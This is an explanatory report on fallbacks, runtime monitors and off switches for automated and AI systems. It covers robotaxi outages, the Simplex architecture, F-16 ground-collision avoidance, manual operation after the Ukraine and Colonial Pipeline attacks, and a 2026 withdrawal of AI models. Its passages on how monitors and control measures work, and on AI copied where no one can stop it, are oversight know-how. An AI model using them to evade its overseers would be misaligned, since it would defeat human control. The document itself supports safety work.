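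The police blamed a "system failure" without explaining it. EVMagz, a less reliable source, reported that Apollo Go's customer service had mentioned network problems, and that unnamed industry insiders thought the cars had stopped as a built-in safety response. If the insiders are right, every car may have stopped as designed when it lost contact, but the stopped cars were still a hazard. Under a rule like the European Union's, which lets autonomous mobile machines run only while their link is active, anyone who disrupted the mobile network could stop a city's robotaxis in the same way.

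The Chinese government responded by suspending new licences for level 4 vehicles and telling local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension halted expansion by Baidu and its competitors but did not require cars already in service to stop.

### One stopped car and a stopped fleet

When one car stops in a lane, other drivers go around it and a technician collects it. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 gets stuck once in 1,000 hours of driving. If the cars fail independently, about one gets stuck every hour. Cummings estimates that resolving such a delay takes 20 minutes on average, so a single crew could keep up.

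Independent faults would almost never stop 100 cars in the same hour, but a shared cause easily can. The same crew would then need 33 hours to clear them, even if it could get through the traffic. The cars have a lot in common, like the duplicate channels in a plant's shutdown system. They run the same software, use the same mobile networks and call the same remote staff.

Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were also blocking other robotaxis. Someone may have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff handle each car separately.

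The emergency services are another shared resource. In a blackout or an earthquake, police officers are already directing traffic and dispatchers are answering more calls than usual. The same event can disable traffic lights and phone masts, so the cars need the most help when remote staff are hardest to reach and ambulances most need clear roads. A car that can park itself without a connection would avoid part of this problem.

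The companies have a good argument that stopping is still right for most single faults. A car with a damaged sensor might not detect a child in the road, while a stationary car with flashing lights on a slow city street is fairly easy to avoid. Their overall safety record also supports them. According to a CNN investigation summarised in Maxwell (2026), *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, Waymo's data show significantly fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. By December 2025 the company's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver.

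Those data come from the company itself, though, and they count crashes, not harms such as a patient waiting 40 minutes longer for an ambulance. They are also averages over mostly ordinary days, so even a very good average is little help in predicting how the cars will behave in the next blackout. According to GSMinfo, San Francisco's city government now thinks that robotaxis work well in normal conditions but not in unusual ones, and it uses virtual boundaries to keep them away from large events.

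Regulators can limit a fleet in the same way. In November 2026, Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide after California barred its cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the cars had been driving through construction zones. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that Waymo had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. The restriction took the cars off the roads where stopping in a lane is most dangerous but still let them carry passengers on city streets.

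## Handing control to a simpler controller: the Simplex architecture and fighter jets

A driverless car can stop, even if it stops in a bad place, but a fighter jet diving toward the ground with an unconscious pilot can't. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with software that takes over in the last seconds before a crash, pulls the aircraft out of the dive and gives control back to the pilot.

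Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. A separate monitor checks a complex controller while it operates and switches to a trusted one before the system crosses a safety limit. A plant's safety instrumented system also uses a separate monitor, but it shuts the process down, while runtime assurance keeps the physical system running and changes only the controller.

### The Simplex architecture

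The best-known design is the Simplex architecture of Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that building software in diverse ways makes it robust, and proposed "using simplicity to control complexity". A complicated program controls the system, and a simpler, thoroughly verified program is ready to take over.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They run the fast program where it can rearrange the list but can't add, delete or change anything on it. When it finishes, a small verified program checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow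 program does the sorting. The result is correct every time, regardless of how the fast program works.

A physical system is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. Sha's answer was to check something easier, which is whether the simple controller could still recover if the system carried out the command. If it could, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. The cycle has four steps:

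1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
2. The monitor predicts the state that the system would reach a moment later.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could keep the system safe from there.
4. If so, a switch passes the command on unchanged. If not, it sends the simple controller's command instead.

The recoverable region is the set of all states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. With that term, the rule fits on two lines, much as *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) presents it:

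- command = the complex controller's, if the predicted next state is in the recoverable region
- command = the simple controller's, otherwise

A system that starts inside the region never leaves it, because every command either leads to another state in the region or comes from the simpler controller, which can keep it there. This is true however the complex controller works, so engineers can rewrite or replace that controller without repeating the proof.

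In the Simplex architecture, the complex controller can only do things the simple one could recover from. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is sophisticated and specially written. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which airlines had relied on for over 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the 777 within the range the older laws can handle.

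According to Sha, engineers also have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller runs on time and keeps working through every fault the designers planned for.

The designer also has to choose when to hand control back. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish two methods. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger has passed, so it may switch back and forth rapidly. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out equipment. A latched system waits for a further condition, which can be a manual reset, as with a factory emergency stop.

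### When control has to pass

The recoverable region has to exclude states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but the system can no longer be saved. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time.

Suppose that a car is travelling at v = 20 metres per second (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller can brake at b = 5 m/s². It needs v² / 2b = 400 / 10 = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take τ = 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers another 4 metres first:

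distance needed = vτ + v² / 2b = 4 + 40 = 44 metres

The simple controller has to take over by the time the car is 44 metres away. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 2 metres to that distance, so a one-second delay makes it 60 metres.

The 44-metre figure assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay, but a faulty controller might be accelerating it. At 3 m/s², the car would be travelling at 20.6 m/s when the brakes engaged and would need about 46.5 metres in total to stop. Simplex is meant to keep the car safe whatever the complex controller does, so the designer should use the larger number.

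An aircraft's recoverable region depends on many more quantities than distance and speed. Engineers can calculate the region in advance, which makes it quick to check whether the aircraft is inside it, but Hobbs and colleagues say that this is often impractical for complicated systems and tends to produce a region smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the computer can simulate the recovery repeatedly during operation. This is usually manageable, but small prediction errors grow the further ahead it simulates.

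The simulated recovery has to end in a state the system can stay in. A car can stop in a safe place, an aeroplane can fly in a circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Circling is about as close to a safe state as an aeroplane can get in the air, and the aeroplane can do it only until its fuel runs out.

### Correcting the command instead

Switching can be abrupt. In the example, the car follows the complex controller's commands until it is 44 metres from the obstacle, and then brakes as hard as it can. Control barrier functions allow a gentler correction. They leave the complex controller in charge but change its command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe.

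The method needs a measure of the remaining safety margin, h, which is positive inside the recoverable region and zero at its edge. For the car, ignoring the delay, the margin is the distance that would be left over after a full stop: h = d − v² / 2b, where d is the distance to the obstacle. Every command then has to satisfy this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The designer chooses the positive constant γ. (The general version replaces γh with any function that is zero when h is zero and always increases with h.) The condition lets the margin shrink, but the maximum rate falls as the margin gets smaller and reaches zero at the edge. If the equipment can always produce some command that meets the condition, h is a control barrier function. At each step, a computer finds the permitted command closest to the complex controller's command.

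For the moving car, the condition limits acceleration to b(γh / v − 1). With γ = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 80 m | Accelerate at up to 5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | Hold its speed, but not accelerate |
| 60 m | 20 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 40 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 5 m/s² |

The correction begins earlier than a switch would and builds up gradually. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets people anywhere upload programs to drive its small robots. Checking every program beforehand would be impractical, so the laboratory passes the programs' commands through a filter of this kind, which changes them only as much as needed to prevent collisions.

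Hobbs and colleagues say these filters eliminate chatter, while *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering among the filters' problems. Both could be right, since a filter that is smooth in the equations may still chatter when a computer updates it at intervals using noisy measurements.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

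The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the complex controller. The simple controller performs one manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), a page on the US military media site DVIDS, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

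*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a presentation by the project's manager at NASA, explains how the system predicts a recovery. The computer uses the aircraft's current motion, weight and available thrust to calculate the path that the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, including a short delay, the roll and pull, and the climb afterwards. It also scans a stored map of the terrain ahead and builds a profile from the highest ground in each band of distance. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* says that the recovery starts when the predicted path touches this profile. This works like the car's 44-metre rule, except that the obstacle is terrain and the computer simulates the path instead of using a formula.

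The system waits that long because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. If it took over whenever the ground looked close, it would ruin training flights and attacks, and pilots would switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably be enough to make pilots do so.

To find out how long the system should wait before acting, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots dive toward the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still missed the ground, and used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation doesn't count as a nuisance.

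In flight tests over smooth terrain, crews began with at least four seconds to spare and gradually reduced the margin to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in the Air Force's own magazine, reports 103 test flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

The developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. The system stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, and whenever the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre or a part that the system depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off or choose a setting with smaller safety buffers for low flying. Because of these exceptions, the system won't prevent some crashes. But Hobbs and colleagues say that the ranking was critical to winning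 acceptance for the system, which can't prevent any crashes if pilots keep it switched off.

### The recorded saves

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Auto GCAS first saved a pilot in November 2014, when it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack. In the best-known case, in May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 (about 5,200 to 2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

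The student was unconscious, so neither the warnings in his cockpit nor the experienced pilot watching him could help. A person with a switch to disconnect him from the controls could not have helped either, unless another controller was ready to take over.

Shapiro counted four saves by 2016 and reported that the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* already credits the system, which the laboratory helped develop, with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s on its undated page *Auto GCAS*, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The totals probably differ because the organisations counted at different times.

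Counting a save means judging that the plane would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is fairly safe when the pilot was unconscious, although the pilots in two such cases in 2020 woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, according to Popular Science. The totals leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they don't give a success rate. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, but that is an estimate of its capability rather than a count of results. Still, a dozen pilots saved is strong evidence that an automatic handover can work in ordinary service, with a human back in control moments later.

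### Controllers that nobody can verify

Runtime assurance also offers a way to approve aircraft software that is too complex to verify. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, explains how, mainly for drones. The standards organisation ASTM first published it in 2017. It describes a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and a component that manages incoming data. These must be as dependable as a safety assessment requires, but the complex function they guard need not be. The complex function can use car parts or software whose source code is unavailable, and its maker can update it with less need for new approval. A person can serve as either the complex function or the recovery function.

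One of the standard's worked examples is an autopilot based on machine learning. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a slide deck from Collins Aerospace, argues that a learned component may still behave in surprising ways, but the architecture stops this from affecting safety. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers can use the same kind of filter during training, so that a robot can learn by trial and error without crashing, though researchers were still working out how best to combine the filter with learning.

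The 2026 study that criticised barrier functions for chattering compared several ways to guard unverified high-performance controllers. It judged them by how strong their guarantees are, how much they restrict performance, how much computing they need and how hard they are to certify. Barrier functions need an optimisation at every step. Blending the two controllers' commands is difficult to verify because control passes between them continuously. A third method calculates every state that the system might reach, which takes a lot of computing and tends to overestimate the danger as errors build up. The study favours Simplex, an older and cruder design, for equipment with little computing power that must react quickly, such as drones.

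Runtime assurance isn't always worth having. It adds cost and parts that can fail, and it gives attackers another target, as plant operators learned from the Triton attack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it if a simple controller could do the whole job. They also warn that it doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

### Bad sensors, bad models and missing fallbacks

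The monitor can only act on the data from its sensors. If an F-16's navigation system gave the wrong attitude, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The developers therefore added separate checks that disable Auto GCAS when its data look unreliable. This is reasonable when a trained pilot is flying. If the main controller were an unverified neural network, disabling the monitor would leave the network flying unmonitored, so the designer would need spare sensors or another fallback.

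The prediction also needs a good physical model. Suppose rain has reduced the car's braking from 5 m/s² to 4, but the monitor still switches at 44 metres. After the delay, the car has 40 metres left and needs 50 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s (32 km/h), even though the monitor and switch worked correctly and the mathematics was sound.

Designers usually respond by widening the margin. Hobbs and colleagues describe robust barrier functions, whose condition must hold for every disturbance within a stated range. For the car, a designer could assume braking of 4 m/s² and a 2-metre error in the distance sensor, and switch at 56 metres, which would restrict the car only slightly. To allow for ice, the designer would have to assume braking of 1 m/s² and switch at more than 200 metres, and in a city the car would hardly move. Wide margins bring back the nuisance activations that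 the F-16's developers spent years avoiding, so the range of conditions a guarantee covers depends partly on what people will tolerate.

The fallback also has to be available at every moment. Hobbs and colleagues describe a safeguard in which the computer stores the last recovery path it found to be safe and follows it if it can't find a new one. This lets engineers use even an unverified program to search for recovery paths, because another program checks each path before the system relies on it. But a stored path is only good while the surroundings stay as predicted, and another car, for example, may have moved into it.

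Two fallbacks can also conflict. Suppose a drone has one recovery function to avoid the ground and another to keep it out of forbidden airspace. If both dangers arise at once, the drone might avoid the ground first and fly into the forbidden area. Developers can combine the functions so that the drone searches for a manoeuvre that satisfies both. The US military has done this for collisions with the ground and with other aircraft, but Hobbs and colleagues say that combining the functions greatly increases cost and development time.

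### Guarantees for one machine and for many

Suppose that two of the cars in the example drive toward each other in the same lane. Each monitor treats the other car as a stationary obstacle and waits until it is 44 metres away before triggering the brakes. Each car then has only 22 metres to stop in, and the delay uses up 4 of them. They collide, each travelling at about 15 m/s (53 km/h). Either car would have stopped safely for a parked one, but each monitor's guarantee assumed a stationary obstacle, and the other car was moving.

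Something similar happened on a far larger scale in the Iberian blackout, when relays that protected individual solar farms made conditions worse for the rest of the grid.

Engineers have a reply to this too, called compositional verification. They write a contract for each component that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees. They then prove that the components' guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions. The two cars could each guarantee to stop within their own half of the gap and assume that the other will do the same. Both would then brake when they were 88 metres apart and stop in time.

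That works if both cars carry the system and one organisation, or a common standard, sets the terms, but not if the other car is an old one with a distracted driver. For a power grid, a complete set of contracts would have to cover thousands of generators and data centres with different owners, each of whom would need to disclose how their equipment reacts to a disturbance. Grid models can't yet predict those reactions for most of the data centre load that NERC surveyed, so such contracts are a long way off.

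## Cutting off the computers and working by hand: Ukraine's grid in 2015 and Colonial Pipeline in 2021

The Simplex architecture hands control to a simpler computer, but many rules and emergency plans hand it to people. Staff disconnect the operational technology, meaning the computers and networks that run physical equipment, and work the switches and valves by hand. Three Ukrainian power companies did this during an attack in 2015 and restored power the same evening. When Colonial Pipeline feared in 2021 that an attack might reach its operational technology, it stopped pumping altogether, and drivers in the eastern United States ran short of petrol.

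### Ukraine, 23 December 2015

One afternoon in 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional power companies in Ukraine. Operators at one company saw their cursors move by themselves and open circuit breakers. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers in an update to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a public alert from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

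The operators could watch the attack but not stop it from their own workstations. According to *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2016), staff at one company disabled an administrator account at 4:10 p.m. When that wasn't enough, they shut down the whole control system, and finally the remote connection. The attack was over after about an hour. One company cut off remote access while the attackers were still at work, but only in time to save a single substation.

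In effect, the staff had used a kill switch on their own control system. A circuit breaker stays in position until something moves it, so shutting down the computers didn't cut off anyone who still had power. But operators could no longer monitor or control the substations remotely, so technicians had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. All customers had power again after about six hours. Around Kyiv it took three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing centre.

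The power companies kept working by hand long after the blackout ended. The attackers had destroyed some of the devices that connected the substations to the control rooms, and Idaho National Laboratory says the companies still couldn't operate the breakers remotely more than two months later.

American investigators who visited Ukraine found that the companies had no plan for such an attack. ICS-CERT's fuller alert of the same name (2016), from the US government's response team for industrial control systems, attributes their quick recovery to experience running the network manually. It warns that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation. This explanation for the recovery is plausible, but it rests on interviews with the people involved, and there is no matching attack on a more automated grid to compare it with.

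The outage's small size also helped crews restore power by hand. SANS and E-ISAC rate its effect on the national power system as low, because few of Ukraine's customers lost power, and only briefly. Ten crews that each needed an hour per substation, including the drive, would restore 50 substations in five hours but would need 50 hours to restore 500.

### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from refineries to customers across the southern and eastern United States through about 5,500 miles (8,900 km) of pipe. On 7 May 2021 the company found ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, on its office network. Colonial's control room halted the entire pipeline in about 15 minutes, although the ransomware hadn't stopped any pumps.

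The company did it to contain the threat, according to Cybersecurity Help's *US pipeline regulator proposes nearly $1M fine on Colonial Pipeline*. Nobody knew that morning whether the attackers had also reached the computers that control pumps and valves, or soon would. With that access, they might have been able to damage a high-pressure fuel line.

A stopped pipeline is in a fairly safe state, because the fuel sits in the pipe, but the stoppage can leave customers without fuel. Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned* reported that the attack affected 45% of the East Coast's fuel supply. Colonial began to restart the pipeline on 12 May, after five days. By then petrol prices had risen sharply and some filling stations had run out. Drivers made the shortage worse by panic buying, which Inquirer's *Colonial Pipeline CEO tells Senate cyber defenses were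 compromised* (2021) lists among the consequences.

So most of the public harm came from the precaution, but that doesn't make it a mistake. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told Congress that the shutdown was "absolutely the right decision" and that his employees had done what they were trained to do, according to the trade newsletter article *Colonial Pipeline CEO Testifies Multiple Times Before Congress After Shutdown*. Stopping seems reasonable given what they knew at the time. It is much harder to defend a company that can stop in 15 minutes but has no tested way to deliver fuel while it checks its computers.

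In May 2022 the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA (the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration), proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million against Colonial. It had inspected the company's control room procedures between January and November 2020, before the attack. Railway Age's *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline* quotes the agency's allegation of a "probable failure to adequately plan and prepare for manual shutdown and restart". PHMSA said this contributed to the national impact when the pipeline stayed out of service.

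In *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, the law firm Vinson & Elkins questioned whether forcing a company to work by hand serves safety when the company would rather assess the situation before deciding what, if anything, to run manually. The firm suggested that PHMSA might be using safety rules to pursue goals unrelated to safety, since the harm in 2021 was a fuel shortage and not a spill.

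Vinson & Elkins is right that a tired crew running a fuel line in an unfamiliar way could cause an accident worse than a shortage. But a company can make the choice the firm wants to leave to it only if it has prepared for manual operation. PHMSA's findings about Colonial's planning also predate the attack, so they aren't hindsight. PHMSA's claim about the national impact is weaker, because nobody has shown how much fuel Colonial could have moved by hand. Blount (2021), in *Testimony of Joseph Blount*, said the company had about 950 employees. That is one for every six miles of pipe, before allowing for shifts, holidays and office jobs.

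### What working by hand requires

Operating equipment by hand requires controls that a person standing next to it can use. Ukrainian technicians could close the breakers because the substations still had them. Designers can save money by leaving these controls out, and the omission goes unnoticed until the network fails. If a robotaxi built without a steering wheel stalls, for example, a police officer can't drive it off the road.

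Working by hand also requires enough trained people. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for illness and holidays. A company that has automated 20 such posts therefore needs around 100 trained people to return to manual operation. It might find them for a weekend by cancelling leave and calling in retired staff, but it is unlikely to keep them for two months.

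People working by hand need information that doesn't depend on the computers they have just disconnected. Around Kyiv, the power company could no longer monitor its network, and the attackers had flooded its phone lines, so customers couldn't tell it where the power was out. Whitehead and colleagues report that this slowed its response. Wiring diagrams, normal settings and phone numbers have to be on paper or on an offline computer, and someone has to update them whenever the plant changes.

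Finally, the process has to be slow enough for people to control by hand. Food in a refrigerated warehouse warms over hours, and an electricity customer can usually wait for a technician, but the Iberian grid collapsed in about half a minute, too fast for anyone to intervene by hand. When people run a system this fast "manually", protection relays and other automatic devices normally still handle the fastest dangers. An organisation therefore has to know which automatic functions it must keep.

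SANS and E-ISAC advise power companies to rehearse cutting off remote access and separating their control systems from other networks. They also want companies to be able to run the grid as separate islands if they can't quickly replace damaged equipment. ICS-CERT adds that a contingency plan should assume that the control system is actively working against safe operation. This is stricter than planning for a breakdown, because staff know they can't rely on screens that have gone dark, but an attacker who controls the system may make the screens show a healthy plant, as the attackers intended at the refinery in the Triton case.

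### Skills that fade

People who plan for manual operation assume that staff can still do work they have watched a computer do for years. Researchers have tested this assumption in medicine and aviation.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The clinics still did some examinations without AI, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided performance in the three months before the AI arrived with the three months after, across 1,443 patients. Working without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

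The drop is large for experienced doctors over such a short time. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that never got the AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. The study supports the worry about skill loss but doesn't establish how much of the drop AI caused.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The results suggested that pilots kept these mental skills better if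 they actively followed the flight while the automation flew the aircraft.

If that carries over to industrial plants, an operator who hasn't run a unit by hand for three years will still know how to turn a valve, but may not know which one to turn or whether the pressure gauge is wrong. A drill that only checks whether people can use the manual controls would then miss the skill most likely to have faded. But sixteen pilots are a small sample, and running a distillation column is different from flying an aircraft, so plants would have to measure this themselves.

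### The December 2025 principles

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other security agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance focuses on machine learning, large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and AI agents (programs that take actions on their own). It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, but gives no figures.

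The agencies tell operators to make sure that any process using AI can revert to "traditional automation or manual". The automation option matters because in most plants the AI sits on top of an ordinary control system that used to run the process on its own. Staff who switch off the AI can go back to that system instead of opening valves by hand. This is close to Sha's design, with the old controller as the trusted one, provided that engineers keep it working and up to date.

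CISA and its partners also ask operators to decide in advance when to stop using the AI, for example when its output falls below a performance or safety threshold. Emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI, and operators should keep an inventory of the other components that rely on it. Contracts with suppliers should let operators switch off AI features. Operators should ask whether a product can run without a constant connection to its maker, a question that also applies to equipment like the disabled Deye inverters.

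The guidance recommends limiting how far AI may actively control equipment without a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews or approves what it does. It says that large language models "almost certainly" shouldn't make safety decisions. It also acknowledges that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before the operators notice. A person in the loop offers little protection against that unless the AI has to wait for approval, and waiting may defeat the purpose of using AI on a fast process. The agencies also see human involvement as a way to keep people in practice.

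This guidance is voluntary, although some bills would legally require a return to human control. The guidance doesn't specify how long a site should be able to run without AI, or how often it should test this.

### Proving that the fallback works

Some people who work on AI safety want companies to prove that they can run a system without AI before they let AI run it. In a version for chemical plants, a site would have to show that it can operate for 72 hours without AI and stay within its normal safety and quality limits. The site would need:

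- **Triggers.** Staff would switch off the AI, or let it only give advice, if its sensor data looked corrupt, if its commands made the process swing back and forth, if a reading came close to a shutdown limit, or if an experienced operator thought something was wrong.
- **Authority.** The operator at the console could switch it off without asking a manager or the AI team.
- **A time limit.** The crew might have 30 minutes to get the unit stable without AI, and drills would show whether they could.
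- **A gradual return.** After an investigation, the AI would at first only advise while people ran the unit, and would get control back later.

The proposal isn't far ahead of practice. In a field test in Japan, an AI system from the control company Yokogawa ran part of a chemical plant for 35 days. The plant's separate safety systems could still shut the process down, and most chemical plants have similar systems, so losing the AI shouldn't cause an explosion. The proposal addresses the period after the AI is lost, when the plant is still intact but the crew has never run it without the AI.

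The drills might be fairly cheap. If AI raises the output of a plant with $500 million in annual sales by 2%, switching the AI off for 72 hours a year would cost about $82,000 in lost sales. Keeping enough people to run the plant without it could cost far more. Fifty extra operators at $100,000 each would cost $5 million a year, half of the extra sales from the AI. Companies often buy automation to employ fewer people, so a requirement to keep a working fallback would remove some companies' reason for buying it. That is a real drawback of the proposal, but it also means that part of the savings from automation comes from giving up the fallback.

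Drills on a hazardous unit carry some risk too, because they put less practised people in charge of it. Simulators avoid this risk and are the sensible place to start, but a simulated plant behaves only as its programmers expected. Management can also easily make a drill undemanding by announcing the date, picking the best crew and choosing a quiet week, so the plant can pass without being ready for a storm at three in the morning.

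For some uses of AI, people can't serve as the fallback. No bank, for example, could hire enough staff to check every card payment by hand. A second proposal would therefore require AI providers to be able to switch customers quickly to a weaker but more trusted model, or to ordinary software, and to test the switch beforehand. Its supporters compare this to the backup generators that hospitals must have. They argue that providers won't do this unless required to, because they keep the profits of normal operation while everyone else would share the harm from a catastrophe.

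Keeping an older model as a backup would make switching off a dangerous one less disruptive, but a backup model is harder to arrange than a backup generator. A generator's electricity works in the same sockets, while software built around one model may fail when it gets answers from another. The provider also has to keep the older model running on enough computers to handle everyone's work at once. If the same company trained both models on similar data, the older one may have the same fault, which would be another common-cause failure.

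A similar problem limits what a drill at a single plant can show. A crew that practises alone can call the supplier's engineers, borrow operators from a neighbouring site and bring back recent retirees. If a provider shut down a model that hundreds of plants used, those plants would all need the same people in the same week.

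## Switching off AI services: the withdrawals of 2026 and proposals for a wider off switch

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, switched off a model for all its customers at once. It controlled all access to the model and withdrew it within hours. The model was only three days old, so probably few businesses had come to depend on it. AI agents that have reached another company's systems are harder to deal with, because the company running the agents can't clean up computers it doesn't own. If someone has copied a model onto unknown hardware, there may be no one who can stop it.

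### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards to block requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a government licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied inside the United States too, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law can treat giving controlled technology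 to a foreigner as an export wherever it happens.

In principle, Americans could have kept using both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. In ISO's terms, the only available shutdown had too wide a span of control. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Such controls would let a future order affect fewer people, but companies might have to ask hundreds of millions of users for identity documents.

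IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates Anthropic's public service notice to 00:50 on 13 June. If that is UTC, Anthropic posted it about three and a half hours after receiving the letter. Amazon's cloud service, which also sold access to the models, posted a notice 36 minutes later. Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the copy of that notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The notices don't show exactly when the last customer lost access, but the withdrawal evidently took hours rather than days.

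This cut access, like cancelling the credentials of the model that ran the refrigerated warehouse. The order didn't require Anthropic to delete the model or to stop its American staff from using it.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The Next Web (2026) reported that the suspension affected Anthropic's chat website, its coding and office tools, and the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Anthropic's less powerful models, including Opus 4.8, kept working. By Monday, customers who had been using Fable 5 on Friday had either switched to something else or stopped that work.

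Losing a longer-established model would be more disruptive. A legal article on Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy firm that uses an AI agent to take on new clients, run compliance checks and set up billing. The firm might cope without the agent for a few days, but several weeks could be disastrous. It would probably get no compensation, because Anthropic's standard terms let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits, without liability for the customer's losses. Hosting the model in the customer's own country wouldn't help, because the provider could still shut it off remotely.

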